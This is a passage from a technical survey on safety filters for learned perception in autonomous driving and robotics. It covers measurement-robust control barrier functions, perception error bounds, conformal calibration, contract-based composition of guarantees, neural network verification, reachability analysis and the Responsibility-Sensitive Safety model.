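Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Differentiable Control Barrier Functions for Vision-based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, added a BarrierNet after a network that estimates the state from a forward-facing camera. They trained some of the network's neurons to output the car's distance from the lane centre, its heading relative to the road, the distance along the road to the obstacle, and the obstacle's lateral position. Deeper neurons output speed and steering angle, whose rates of change are the proposed acceleration and steering rate. BarrierNet then solves a QP that corrects the proposal. A disc covers the obstacle, and the barrier is the squared distance from the car to the disc's centre, minus the disc's squared radius. Two more barriers keep the car in its lane.

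The data came from about two hours of real driving in various seasons and weather. The VISTA simulator turned the recordings into new camera views with added obstacles, and an MPC controller with access to the true positions supplied the correct commands. This produced about 400,000 training images. The table gives the results for driving past an obstacle in the same simulator.

| System | Crash rate | Minimum clearance |
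|---|---|---|
| No barriers | 53% | 0.43 m |
| BarrierNet, obstacle position from the camera network | 28% | 0.55 m |
| BarrierNet, true obstacle position | 3% | 0.61 m |

The layer roughly halved the crash rate. Supplying the true obstacle position removed most of the remaining crashes, so perception error accounts for about 25 of the 28 percentage points. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the last 3 points may come from an inaccurate model of the car's motion and from movement between commands, which would be failures of premise 3. Crashes became more frequent as estimation errors grew. Errors in the obstacle's lateral position did the most harm because that position roughly determines which side the car should pass on.

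The researchers also drove a full-size car on a snow-covered test site, giving the network only camera images. Most of the obstacles were virtual, inserted into the images using precise satellite positioning, and only a few runs used a real parked car. In the trajectories they show, the car with BarrierNet kept more clearance and stayed on the road better in sharp turns. They report no crash rate for these drives, so the quantitative evidence comes from simulation alone.

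Xiao and colleagues call the system "safety guaranteed" and state in the caption of their opening figure that the method guarantees collision avoidance. The theorem behind these claims applies when the barrier conditions are computed from the true state. With camera estimates, it guarantees only that the command satisfies those conditions for the obstacle position the network estimates, so a crash rate of 28 per cent does not contradict it. They also acknowledge that an unfamiliar input could make the QP infeasible.

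### Tightening the constraint

The main approach is to bound the perception error and tighten the constraint until it holds for every state the bound allows. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020) derived such a condition in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*. A barrier function for which this condition can always be met is called a measurement-robust control barrier function.

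Write the rate of change of h as a(x) + b(x)·u, where b(x)·u is the part that the command controls. The ordinary CBF condition is c(x, u) ≥ 0, with

c(x, u) = a(x) + b(x)·u + αh(x).

The controller can calculate c only at x̂. Suppose that x̂ lies within a distance ε of x, and that a, b and αh change by at most L_a, L_b and L_h per unit of distance between two states. Moving from x̂ to x can then lower c by at most ε(L_a + L_h + L_b‖u‖), where ‖u‖ is the size of the command. So c(x, u) ≥ 0 whenever

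a(x̂) + b(x̂)·u + αh(x̂) ≥ ε(L_a + L_h + L_b‖u‖).

This is a second-order-cone constraint on u, which standard solvers can handle. When ε is zero, it is the ordinary condition.

If the braking car's speed is known exactly and its distance to the obstacle is known to within 10 m, the error affects only the term αh. With α = 1, the condition becomes u ≤ −5 + 5(ĥ − 10)/v, where ĥ is the margin calculated from the estimate. This restores the safe commands in every row of the table of misperceived distances. However, the car stops earlier than necessary unless the software overestimates the distance by the full 10 m. It stops 10 m short of the obstacle if the estimate is correct, and 20 m short if the software underestimates the distance by 10 m.

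Tightening can also leave no permitted command even when the state is safe. If the obstacle is 45 m away and the software reports 45 m, full braking would stop the car with 5 m to spare, but the tightened condition requires −6.25 m/s², which is more than the brakes can deliver. The change made to satisfy premise 4 therefore violates premise 2. The car in this example can still brake fully, but a vehicle that has to steer around an obstacle has no such obvious fallback.

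Stronger actuators don't always help. Each extra unit of command raises the left side of the condition by at most ‖b(x̂)‖ and the right side by εL_b. If ε is greater than ‖b(x̂)‖/L_b, stronger commands only make the condition harder to satisfy, because the direction in which a command changes h is then uncertain. Dean and colleagues note that designers often relax the condition so that a solution always exists, which gives up the guarantee.

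*Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Cosner, Singletary and colleagues, 2021) reports the method's first hardware test, on a Segway, a two-wheeled balancing vehicle. The test combined the method with a simulated backup manoeuvre, much as PS2-RL later did. The Segway drove at 1 m/s towards a line 2 m from the origin of its starting area and had to stay behind it, using a position estimate from an onboard camera. With the ordinary filter, the estimated position stayed behind the line while the true position crossed it after 6.7 seconds. With the tightened condition and an error bound of 0.4 m, both stayed behind it. This clearly demonstrates the mechanism, but only in one scenario. The researchers set the bound from errors measured with a motion-capture system and estimated some of the constants L by sampling, so the theorem's inputs were empirical.

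### Error bounds near the training data

A bound ε is easy to state for a sensor with a known tolerance, but much harder to establish for a network that processes images. Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, found conditions under which the error of a learned perception map stays bounded near its training data. They consider a system with known linear dynamics and assume that the state determines the image. If the error is at most R₀ at the training states, and changes by at most S per unit of distance within a distance r of each one, then it is at most R₀ + Sδ at a distance δ ≤ r from the nearest training state.

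This bound helps only if the system stays near the training states, and perception errors can push it away from them. Let D be how far the system would stray from the training states without perception errors, and let Φ be the largest deviation that the controller can produce per unit of perception error. Then δ ≤ D + Φ(R₀ + Sδ), which rearranges to

δ ≤ (D + ΦR₀)/(1 − SΦ).

The argument works if SΦ is below 1 and the right-hand side is at most r. For example, if D = 0.5 m, R₀ = 0.1 m, S = 0.2 and Φ = 2, the system stays within about 1.17 m of its training states, and the perception error stays below about 0.33 m. If S is 0.5 instead, SΦ equals 1 and the argument gives no bound. A designer can lower Φ by making the controller less sensitive to its measurements, but the controller then tracks its target less closely.

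Dean and colleagues argue that the condition is necessary for some systems, even though robust methods of this kind are often considered too cautious. If the condition fails in those systems, some error function with slope S makes the closed loop unstable. They also tested controllers that steer using dashboard-camera images in the driving simulator CARLA. Controllers designed with the condition stayed near the training data over 200 runs, while standard controllers drifted away from it until perception failed.

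The constant S must also be estimated from data. Dean and colleagues take extra samples around each training state and set S to the largest slope they observe plus a margin. The margin depends on a further smoothness assumption, and the number of samples needed for a given spacing grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

Dean and colleagues (2020) model the error as at most Lγ + σ/√n, where n is the number of training states within a distance γ, L measures how quickly the correct answer changes and σ reflects noise in the training labels. With L = 0.5, γ = 0.2 and σ = 1, 100 nearby examples give a bound of 0.2, and 400 give 0.15. More data cannot bring the bound below 0.1 unless γ shrinks too. By this formula, the most data is needed at states where the barrier tolerates the least error.

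They present this as a simplified model. For a basic averaging estimator, a bound of this form holds with high probability at any one fixed input, but extending it to all inputs at once is harder. In their simulation, which used 800 labelled images, they assumed an error of at most 0.2. The protected run stayed safe, but its largest error was 0.201, slightly above the bound they had chosen for those conditions.

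The assumption that the state determines the image is hard to defend on a public road. Two images taken from the same position can differ in light, weather and traffic, so an image taken near a training state may not resemble a training image. For measurement-robust CBFs, Dean and colleagues also assume the converse, that each measurement determines the state. But a single image doesn't show how fast another car is moving, and they leave estimators that combine successive measurements to future work.

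### Statistical calibration

Conformal prediction avoids these smoothness assumptions by measuring errors on examples the network did not train on. With 999 such examples and a target of 99 per cent, the bound is the 990th smallest error. The error on a new example then falls within the bound with at least 99 per cent probability, regardless of the network or the distribution of its errors.

The probability applies to one new example rather than a whole journey. At 30 images a second, a 1 per cent failure rate allows an excessive error about every three seconds on average. The tightened barrier condition requires the bound to hold at every moment. Dean and colleagues (2019) cite an estimate that one such statistical measure needs billions of samples to guarantee 99.999 per cent reliability.

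Conformal prediction also requires exchangeability, which means roughly that the calibration examples and the new one come from the same conditions in no informative order. This assumption can fail when engineers use data collected with one controller to design another, because the new controller visits different states and its camera produces different images. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) bounds the worst shift that a change of policy can cause, and carries a probabilistic guarantee over to the new policy. Other researchers handle arbitrary shifts with adaptive methods that adjust the bound during operation, but according to the same paper these generally provide no probabilistic guarantee for the controlled system.

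A single error bound for all situations is also needlessly conservative in the easier ones. *Formation-Aware Adaptive Conformalized Perception for Safe Leader-Follower Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) considers robots that follow one another by camera. Their perception errors are small when the leader is near the centre of the image and much larger when it is near the edge. A global bound would apply the large margin everywhere, so the method calibrates a separate bound for each category of situation.

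*Belief Space Control of Safety-Critical Systems Under State-Dependent Measurement Noise* (Walia, Black and colleagues, 2025) replaces the fixed bound with a probability distribution over the state, whose spread depends on where the system is. In simulations of a vehicle on a winding path, its controller failed in none of the runs, while one that assumed the same noise everywhere failed in about 14 per cent. However, the simulated errors followed the same noise model that the controller assumed, so the test does not show how well the controller would work with a real camera.

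### How current filters trade safety against caution

*Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) proposes one alternative to the measurement-robust condition, the robust CBF (R-CBF), which uses a different safety term. The designer can start from any ordinary CBF but has to choose two parameters that don't adapt to the size of the error.

*Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (Rober, Jia and How, 2026) compares several filters on a simulated quadrotor with 12 state variables that has to fly past an obstacle. Each filter had 1,000 runs, each with a random error in the state estimate that stayed constant during the run. The table gives the results at the larger of the two error levels reported.

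| Filter | Collisions | Runs that timed out | Average time to goal | Computation per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CBF | 17.7% | 0% | 4.50 s | 0.47 ms |
| R-CBF, weak setting | 15.5% | 0% | 4.51 s | 0.51 ms |
| R-CBF, strong setting | 3.8% | 0% | 4.54 s | 0.59 ms |
| R-CBF with automatic tuning | 15.7% | 0% | 4.51 s | 0.54 ms |
| Duality CBF | 0% | 2.0% | 4.68 s | 45.28 ms |
| DMR-CBF | 0% | 0% | 4.58 s | 2.27 ms |
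| NMR-CBF | 0% | 0% | 4.56 s | 0.57 ms |

The duality CBF requires one command that is safe for every state within the error bound. If an obstacle is almost straight ahead, it may be slightly to the left in some of those states and slightly to the right in others. Steering either way would turn the vehicle toward the obstacle in some of them, so the vehicle hesitates. The R-CBFs evaluate the condition only at the estimated state and add a safety term, so the vehicle passes quickly but can hit the obstacle if the term is too small.

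The DMR-CBF, one of two methods that Rober and colleagues propose, takes the worst case over all possible states only for the part of the condition that doesn't involve the command. It evaluates the command's effect at the estimated state, which lets the vehicle commit to a side. The method therefore doesn't guarantee safety by itself, but once the filter has chosen a command, a further calculation can certify that the command is safe for every state within the bound. A command that fails this check may still be safe, but its safety is unproven.

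The NMR-CBF keeps the hard constraint but replaces the worst-case calculation of its safety margin with a trained network that predicts how much to tighten the condition. It was faster and slightly less cautious than the worst-case method, but it has no formal guarantee.

Rober and colleagues also tested the NMR-CBF on a four-legged robot that walked between two obstacles using only its internal estimate of its position. The robot underestimated the distance it had travelled by up to 18 per cent, and the researchers added a sideways error of 15 cm. The ordinary CBF avoided collisions in 7 of 10 trials and the NMR-CBF in all 10. At 95 per cent confidence, ten safe trials show only that the failure rate is below about 26 per cent. The researchers had measured the drift beforehand and set the error bound to cover both the drift and the added error, which is impossible for errors nobody has anticipated.

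### Unfamiliar conditions

A bound calibrated in clear weather can fail in fog, and the tightened condition does not detect the change. In *ATOM-CBF*, Yun and Azizan (2025) measured how often collisions occur when unfamiliar scenes make a filter's input unreliable but the filter itself stays the same. They trained a network to locate small round obstacles from the laser scans of a simulated model car, then tested it with much larger squares, triangles and stars. Collisions with an ordinary CBF rose from 0 to 18 per cent. In a simulation of a four-legged robot with a camera, they replaced a sphere in a high-contrast scene with a cube in simulated fog, and collisions rose from 2 to 97 per cent.

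Yun and Azizan use a margin that grows with the network's uncertainty. One way to measure uncertainty is to train several networks on the same task and see how much their outputs differ. Another, called SCOD, compares how sensitive a single network is to the new input with how sensitive it was to its training data. On familiar examples, Yun and Azizan find the largest ratio of actual error to uncertainty score, after removing outliers. In operation, they multiply the current score by this ratio and use the result as ε in the measurement-robust condition, so no human has to supply the true state in the new conditions.

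Both versions eliminated collisions in the unfamiliar conditions, but they differed greatly in how often the model car reached its goal.

| Filter for the model car, unfamiliar obstacles | Reached the goal | Got stuck | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CBF | 63.6% | 18.4% | 18.0% |
| Adaptive margin, SCOD | 96.1% | 3.9% | 0% |
| Adaptive margin, several networks | 33.7% | 66.3% | 0% |

The choice of outliers mattered as much as the choice of uncertainty score. When the researchers kept the outliers in, the SCOD version reached its goal in only 28.3 per cent of runs. The comparison lacks a filter with a fixed margin, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from adapting the margin rather than from having one at all.

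The successful SCOD margin was not a valid error bound. It covered the true distance in only about 21 per cent of cases and the true direction in 54 per cent, so the theorem behind the measurement-robust condition did not apply. Yun and Azizan therefore claim only empirical safety, which they say depends on the uncertainty score detecting unfamiliar inputs. Their networks also always output the position of exactly one obstacle. A larger margin can keep the robot further from that obstacle, but it adds no constraint for any others.

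## Verifying the whole system by combining guarantees

Each of the first five premises depends on its own conditions, and premise 6 requires all these conditions to hold at once in a single machine. The usual way to check this is assume-guarantee reasoning, which gives each component a contract and checks whether the contracts are compatible.

### Contracts for the braking car

A contract is a pair (A, G) of an assumption and a guarantee. A component satisfies it if G holds in every behaviour of the system in which A holds. The basic rule for combining two components is:

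if M₁ satisfies (A, B) and M₂ satisfies (B, C), then M₁ and M₂ together satisfy (A, C).

M₁'s guarantee must imply M₂'s assumption, but the two need not be identical. The table gives contracts for the car braking towards a stationary obstacle. Here h = d − v²/10, as before, and ĥ is the same margin calculated from the estimated distance.

| Component | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | The scene is of a kind for which the error bound holds | The estimated distance is within 10 m of the true one, and the speed is exact |
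| Enforcement layer | The estimates arrive on time | A timely command between −5 and 3 m/s² with u ≤ −5 + 5(ĥ − 10)/v, or full braking if no such command exists |
| Engine and brakes | The road is dry and the command is within its limits | The car accelerates at the commanded rate |
| Vehicle | h ≥ 0 at the start, and u ≤ −5 + 5h/v at every moment | h ≥ 0 at every later moment |

The layer guarantees only a relation between the command and the estimate, so its contract doesn't assume that the estimate is correct. The perception contract implies ĥ − 10 ≤ h, so a command that satisfies the layer's tightened condition also satisfies the true one. If the layer has to brake fully instead, full braking satisfies the true condition whenever h ≥ 0. Once the brakes carry out the command, the vehicle contract guarantees that the car never reaches the obstacle. Without the clause about full braking,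 the argument would fail in safe states where no command satisfies the tightened condition.

One step of this argument is circular. Full braking is sufficient only if h ≥ 0 now, which is the vehicle's guarantee, and that guarantee assumes that the earlier commands were good. The order of events in time resolves the circle. The car starts with h ≥ 0, so its first command is good, so h ≥ 0 when the second command is due, and so on. (The condition must also hold between commands, which needs the extra allowance for held commands.)

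Other circular dependencies cannot be resolved this way. Suppose perception is accurate as long as the car stays near the middle of its lane, where the training images were taken, and the car stays near the middle as long as perception is accurate. Both contracts still hold for a car that has drifted to the edge of the lane and misjudges its position. Ruling out this case requires showing that the car starts near the middle and that a small deviation never causes a perception error large enough to increase it. The condition SΦ < 1, which Dean, Matni and colleagues derived for learned perception, serves this purpose.

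The components must also attach the same meaning to the data they exchange. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls combining local guarantees the central challenge and warns that contracts are insufficient if the interfaces don't preserve that meaning. For instance, perception may measure distance from the camera while the layer treats it as the distance from the front bumper. If the camera sits 2 m behind the bumper, each team can prove its own contract and the car still stops up to 2 m too late.

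### Adding up the failure probabilities

Contracts for cameras and roads hold only with some probability. Suppose the perception contract fails with probability at most 0.001 per hour of driving, the vehicle model (including the brakes) with probability at most 0.0001, and the enforcement layer never. The probability that at least one fails is at most the sum:

0.001 + 0.0001 + 0 = 0.0011 per hour.

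This is the union bound. It doesn't require the failures to be independent, which is useful because rain can obscure a camera's view and make the road slippery at the same time. If they were independent, the result would be almost the same, 0.0010999. Not every failed contract leads to a crash, so 0.0011 is an upper bound on the probability of losing the guarantee, and the crash rate may be much lower.

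A perfect layer cannot lower the other terms. If the layer also failed with probability 0.0001, the total would be 0.0012, so perfecting it would remove a twelfth of the risk. Halving the perception term would reduce the total from 0.0011 to 0.0006. If 1 per cent of driving hours include conditions outside the contracts' assumptions, the bound rises from 0.0011 to 0.0111.

The perception figure of 0.001 per hour is also harder to achieve than it looks. A camera that takes 30 images a second produces 108,000 an hour, so adding the bounds for single images in the same way gives 0.001 per hour only if the probability of an excessive error is below about 10⁻⁸ per image.

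### Combining proofs, tests and assumptions

*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) automates this accounting. Each contract comes with a lower bound p on the probability that it holds and a confidence c in that bound. The evidence for a contract can be a proof checked in Lean (p = 1), a set of simulations, or a stated assumption. Combining two contracts gives the lower bound p₁ + p₂ − 1, again by the union bound, with confidence c₁c₂ if the evidence for each was gathered independently.

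Their main example is an automatic emergency brake. The property is that the car never comes closer than a set distance to the car ahead, over random simulated scenes. Radar, laser and camera each estimate the distance, and the system uses the median of the three. The researchers assume that the radar is accurate if the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser if there is no rain or snow. When both conditions hold, two of the three readings are close to the truth, so the median is too, whatever the camera reports. This proof covers 35 per cent of the scenes. The tool can therefore spend all its simulation time on the other 65 per cent and combine the results with the formula

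p = p₁q + p₂(1 − q),

where q is the share of scenes that the first contract covers. With p₁ = 1 and q = 0.35, a tested bound of 0.93 for the remaining scenes would give about 0.95 overall.

After eight hours of simulation, the tool established with 99.8 per cent confidence that the whole system keeps its distance in at least 94.59 per cent of scenes. Without the sensor specifications, eight hours of simulation gave a lower bound of 91.55 per cent, which the combined method passed within 15 minutes. In the second example, a drone flying in wind has to keep its distance from a wall and the floor, but move closer to either when it is too far away. Proofs and assumptions covered 53 per cent of the scenes. The combined method gave a lower bound of 99.81 per cent, compared with 99.61 per cent from testing alone, both at 99.9 per cent confidence.

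The emergency brake's enforcement layer is a simple filter that commands full braking whenever the estimated distance is too short. Vin and colleagues proved its contract in Lean, so it adds nothing to the failure probability. The remaining 5.4 per cent comes from the other components and the limited number of tests. Vin and colleagues also assume that full braking slows the car as specified with a probability of at least 99 per cent. By the addition rule, more testing of the other components could not raise the guaranteed probability for the whole system above 99 per cent.

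These figures are far too low for a real brake, and they come from a simplified simulation in which each sensor reports the true distance plus artificial errors. Vin and colleagues leave the gap between simulation and reality to future work. The study does show that a partial proof can save a great deal of testing. Such proofs are also becoming easier to obtain. Writing the brake proofs by hand took the researchers a long time, while Anthropic's Claude Code wrote the drone proofs in a few minutes. Lean checks every proof against a theorem that the tool generates from the contract, so it doesn't matter whether a person or an AI wrote the proof.

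### Neural network verifiers

A neural network verifier uses the network's weights to try to prove a property for every input in a given set, whereas simulation treats the network as a black box. Most leading verifiers use bound propagation, which passes a range of inputs through the network layer by layer.

Clipping to the interval from 0 to 1 is a useful example, since it is both an enforcement layer and a small ReLU network:

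y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1).

If x lies between 0 and 2, the first term lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1. Subtracting these ranges gives −1 to 2 for y, although the true range is 0 to 1. The bound is valid but too loose to confirm that the layer works. A verifier can tighten it by splitting the inputs at x = 1 and tracking y as a linear function of x. Then y = x on the first half and y = x − (x − 1) = 1 on the second, which gives the exact range. Repeated splitting is called branch and bound, and a large network can require exponentially many pieces.

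*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports results from the annual competition for these tools, covering seven tools on 16 regular and 9 additional benchmarks. The networks range from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The largest is an image classifier, for which the tools have to prove that changing certain pixels does not change the label. The benchmark closest to the control problems here tests whether a neural safety certificate keeps a system in its safe set, using networks with 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and two to six inputs. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 2,575 problems in the regular track, with 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples.

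In a system-level argument, a contract can also fail because the verifier is wrong. Three tools gave a total of 62 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, though 55 of them came from a sampling-based tool whose developer describes its proofs as unsound. Kaulen and colleagues also found counterexamples that broke a property on one computer but not on another because of rounding.

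### Can verifiers handle an enforcement layer?

The layer types listed for the competition's benchmarks don't include a projection or a QP, and the closest is a clipping operation. In one benchmark, the networks predict power flows without enforcing the grid's constraints, and the tools have to prove that the worst violation stays below a threshold.

Whether a verifier can handle an enforcement layer depends mainly on whether the constraints are fixed. HardNet-Aff with a fixed matrix A consists of linear operations and ReLUs, so any verifier for ReLU networks can process it. Nearest-point projection onto a fixed polyhedron is also piecewise linear, with one linear formula for each possible set of active constraints. Its optimality conditions require, for each inequality, that either the multiplier λᵢ or the slack sᵢ is zero. A verifier can express this choice with a variable zᵢ that is 0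 or 1:

0 ≤ λᵢ ≤ M·zᵢ and 0 ≤ sᵢ ≤ M·(1 − zᵢ),

where M is a number larger than any multiplier or slack that can occur. *Learning Lyapunov Functions for Piecewise Affine Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2020) uses this encoding for a neural controller followed by a QP projection. The projection keeps the system inside a chosen set, and the verification is meant to establish that every trajectory in the set converges to the target state. Schwan, Jones and Kuhn (2022), in *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming*, cover ReLU networks, QP solutions and MPC in one framework. They prove a fast controller stable by bounding its largest deviation from a slower one already known to be stable. Both methods assume that the solver returns the exact solution.

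A solver that stops early has to be verified differently. *Verification of First-Order Methods for Parametric Quadratic Optimization* (2024) treats a fixed number of solver steps as a computation of fixed depth, much like a neural network. Πnet, the layer by Grontas and colleagues, can be treated the same way. When its constraints are linear and fixed, each round is a linear operation followed by clipping, so 50 rounds act like 50 more layers for the verifier to process.

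Constraints that change with the input are harder to verify. *PoSafeNet* (2026) writes the projection onto a single safety inequality as a ReLU formula whose coefficients depend on the state, so the verifier has to bound products and a quotient. With several constraints, the projection involves a matrix inverse, as in the projection step that Lastrucci and Schweidtmann use in ENFORCE. Suppose the two rows of A are (1, 0) and (1, s), with s between 0.01 and 1. Inverting A Aᵀ means dividing by s², and 1/s² ranges from 1 to 10,000. If the range of s includes zero, 1/s² has no finite bound.

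Researchers have found ways around this for particular cases. *FI-ODE* (2022) reports that CROWN, a predecessor of α,β-CROWN, could not analyse a layer that solves a CBF quadratic program. It therefore uses CROWN up to that layer and bounds the layer's output separately by solving the quadratic program at the ends of the input ranges. *Neural Network-assisted Interval Reachability for Systems with Control Barrier Function-Based Safe Controllers* (2025) replaces the optimisation with an ordinary network that approximates it. This makes the analysis fast, but the result applies only to the approximation, and extending it to the real controller requires a bound on the difference between the two.

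The constraint itself needs no verifier, because it follows from the layer's formula for every input and all weights. *Learning Safety-Compatible Observers for Unknown Systems* (2025) uses a HardNet layer to enforce the inequality that the system's safety certificate has to satisfy. This leaves only the layer's rank condition to verify, which is that a certain gradient is never zero. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) describes the general pattern. Engineers derive a specification for the network from the system's safety property. A neural verifier proves that the network meets it, and a theorem prover shows that the system is therefore safe, possibly for unlimited time. The researchers know of only one earlier attempt to verify a system this way. If the specification is a constraint that an enforcement layer can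 handle, the layer replaces the neural verifier, and its guarantee still holds after retraining.

### Reachability analysis

Closed-loop reachability analysis examines the whole control loop at once. It starts with a set of possible states and calculates a set that contains every state the system can be in after one step, then after two, and so on. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for the number of steps calculated.

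The main difficulty is that the computed sets grow larger than they should. For example, a system that rotates its state by 45 degrees at each step returns to its starting state after eight steps. But if the analysis stores each set as an upright square, it must enclose a tilted square at every step, and the new square is 1.41 times as wide as the last. After eight steps, the square is 16 times as wide as at the start. More flexible shapes reduce this growth but take more computation. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) computes exact sets for ReLU networks with binary variables for units that can switch on or off, and limits the number of these variables when the exact calculation would become too large. Its system model is itself a neural network that approximates the machine, so the safety of the real machine also depends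 on the approximation error.

*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) avoids the growing shapes by working on a grid. Let l(x) be the distance from state x to the failure region, negative inside it. For each grid point x, the method calculates V(x), the smallest value of l on the worst trajectory from x when an adversary picks the perception errors within given bounds. If V(x) is positive, a system that starts at x stays safe.

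In their first study, a small aircraft taxis at 5 m/s and steers by a neural network's estimates from camera images. They proved that an aircraft starting on the centreline stays within 10 m of it for 20 seconds. The proof assumes known equations of motion and estimation errors within a bound that covers 99.68 per cent of those seen on simulated test images. When the bound was widened to cover 99.7 per cent, the original controller failed the check but controllers with other settings passed, so the method can also help to choose a controller. The calculation took at most two seconds. But real errors would exceed the bound in about one image in 300, and the proof doesn't apply to a run in which that happens.

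In the second study, a rover drives among obstacles in the dark for up to five seconds while its position error grows by 0.1 m per second. One controller is a neural network, and α,β-CROWN took about 30 minutes to bound its possible commands. The other is an MPC controller. Lin and colleagues also tested it with 10,000 random simulations from every grid point, but these missed many states from which the worst errors lead to a collision. On a simplified problem, the tool NNV, which propagates sets, marked a region as possibly unsafe that was 1.9 to 3.2 times as large as the one Lin and colleagues' method marked.

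The rover has only three state variables, but with time included the grid has 100 million points, which is close to the method's practical limit. An enforcement layer could simplify the other part of the calculation, because the method needs only the range of commands that the controller can issue in each state, and the layer limits that range to C(x̂) whatever the network computes. This range may be wider than the one α,β-CROWN finds, which would make the result more conservative, but it would still hold after the network is retrained.

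### Cameras and new environments

Lin and colleagues assume a bound on the perception error, but the analysis can instead include the images themselves. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, treat an image as a set of parts that move in known ways, such as the two links of a robot arm. From a range of arm angles, they calculate a range for every pixel, pass these ranges through the controller and the equations of motion, and obtain a set that contains all possible next states. They apply this method to three standard simulated control tasks, including a pole balanced on a cart. Like the error bounds near training data, the method assumes that the state determines the image.

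In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025), Peper, Miao and colleagues use measured error rates instead. They divide the states into cells and estimate from recorded runs how often the vision system reports each wrong cell. Because the data are limited, they express each rate as an interval. Three errors in 100 images, for example, give a 95 per cent interval from about 0.6 to 8.5 per cent. A model checker uses the worst rates within these intervals to calculate an upper limit β on the probability that the system fails its task. In one test, a simulated car must gain enough momentum to climb a hill, using a camera for its position. The controller and the equations of motion are known, and the recorded runs must be independent samples from the same environment.

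Their method also addresses a change of environment by using new data to calculate the probability, 1 − γ, that the error rates in the new environment still lie within the old intervals. If they do, the old limit β applies. With β = 0.01 and γ = 0.05, the overall probability of failure could be as high as 0.05 + 0.95·0.01, or about 0.06. In their tests, the method reliably distinguished familiar from changed environments. Fog would therefore produce a large γ, provided that someone has collected data in fog.

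### End-to-end steering between the test conditions

Some driving systems use one network to turn camera images directly into steering, with no separate perception step. According to the survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), formal verification of such systems is much less developed than testing on benchmarks. In *Testing Between the Test Cases* (September 2026), Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher applied CROWN to four small steering networks with about 5,000 to 102,000 ReLUs. The networks had no enforcement layer and drove a simulated car at a constant 20 mph on a highway and a city road. For each road, one network was trained only in clear weather, and the other also in fog, at night and in low sun.

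At points along each route, the researchers captured a clear image and a degraded image from the same position. They then considered every blend of the two,

x(s) = x_clear + s·(x_degraded − x_clear), for s from 0 to 1.

The car has 0.67 m of room on either side within its lane. A constant steering error δ moves it sideways by v²T²δ/(2L) in T seconds, where v is its speed and L is the distance between its axles. With T = 1.85 seconds, a value the researchers fitted to the highway runs, the car reaches the edge of the lane if δ is 0.84 degrees. They tried to prove that the steering deviation caused by the weather, averaged along the route, stays below this limit for every combination of blend strengths.

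Excluding the clear-weather cases, where the deviation is zero by definition, the tests covered 12 combinations of network, road and condition. The verifier's verdict matched the driving test in ten. In the other two, the network stayed in its lane but the verifier did not certify it, so no certified network left its lane. The table shows the four most informative cases, all on the city road, with deviations as multiples of the limit.

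| Network and condition | Full strength | Worst uniform strength | Worst varying strength | Driving test at full strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear-trained, fog | 0.69 | 1.01, at s = 0.41 | not reported | left the lane |
| Clear-trained, low sun | 0.37 | 1.87, at s = 0.60 | not reported | left the lane |
| Mixed-trained, fog | below 1 | below 1 | 1.18 | stayed in the lane |
| Mixed-trained, night | below 1 | below 1 | 1.21 | stayed in the lane |

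In the last two cases, the verifier found a real weakness, but only for weather that changes from point to point in the most harmful way. Ghalan and colleagues argue that the first two cases show the value of checking intermediate strengths, because a check at full strength alone would have certified networks that fail. They are right about that, but their explanation of the failures is less convincing. The car left its lane at full strength, where the calculated deviation was well within the limit, so a larger deviation at some weaker strength can't be the cause. The criterion probably misses something that happens in the closed loop, such as a car starting to drift, which changes its view of the road to one the captured images don't cover.

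The proof therefore covers average steering at fixed positions, and extending it to show that the car stays in its lane depends on the fitted value of T and a simple model of the car's motion. The proof also assumes that the network responds to a blend of two images as it would to real fog of intermediate density. An enforcement layer could limit the steering directly, but it would need the car's position in the lane as an input. An end-to-end network doesn't output that position, so the designer would have to add a separate estimator, with its own perception contract and its own term in the union bound.

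## What safety-critical deployment requires

Premise 5 is that the safe set captures what safety requires. This is easy to satisfy for a car braking towards a stationary obstacle, because the car only has to be able to stop in time. If the obstacle is a moving car, the distance needed depends on what its driver does next, so the designer has to make an assumption about the driver's behaviour.

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) requires that a self-driving car never cause an accident and that it allow for reasonable mistakes by other drivers. Requiring the car to rule out every accident would be too strict for public roads. A car on a motorway with others ahead, behind and on both sides cannot prevent a crash if they drive into it, and a rule against being in that position would keep it off the road. The model, developed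 at the company Mobileye, is called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). It formalises the duty of care, the legal principle that people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others.

### The minimum following distance

RSS turns five common-sense rules into mathematics. They concern hitting a car from behind, cutting in, right of way, limited visibility, and avoiding accidents that others cause. The rule about the car in front gives a formula. Suppose that car travels at speed v_f and brakes at no more than b_max. The car behind travels at v_r, needs a response time ρ, may accelerate at up to a during that time, and then brakes at b_min or harder. The smallest safe gap is

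d_min = v_r·ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max),

or zero if this is negative. The first three terms are the distance the rear car covers before it stops, and the last is the front car's stopping distance. If the front car is stationary and the response time is zero, the formula reduces to the 40 m that the braking car needs at 20 m/s.

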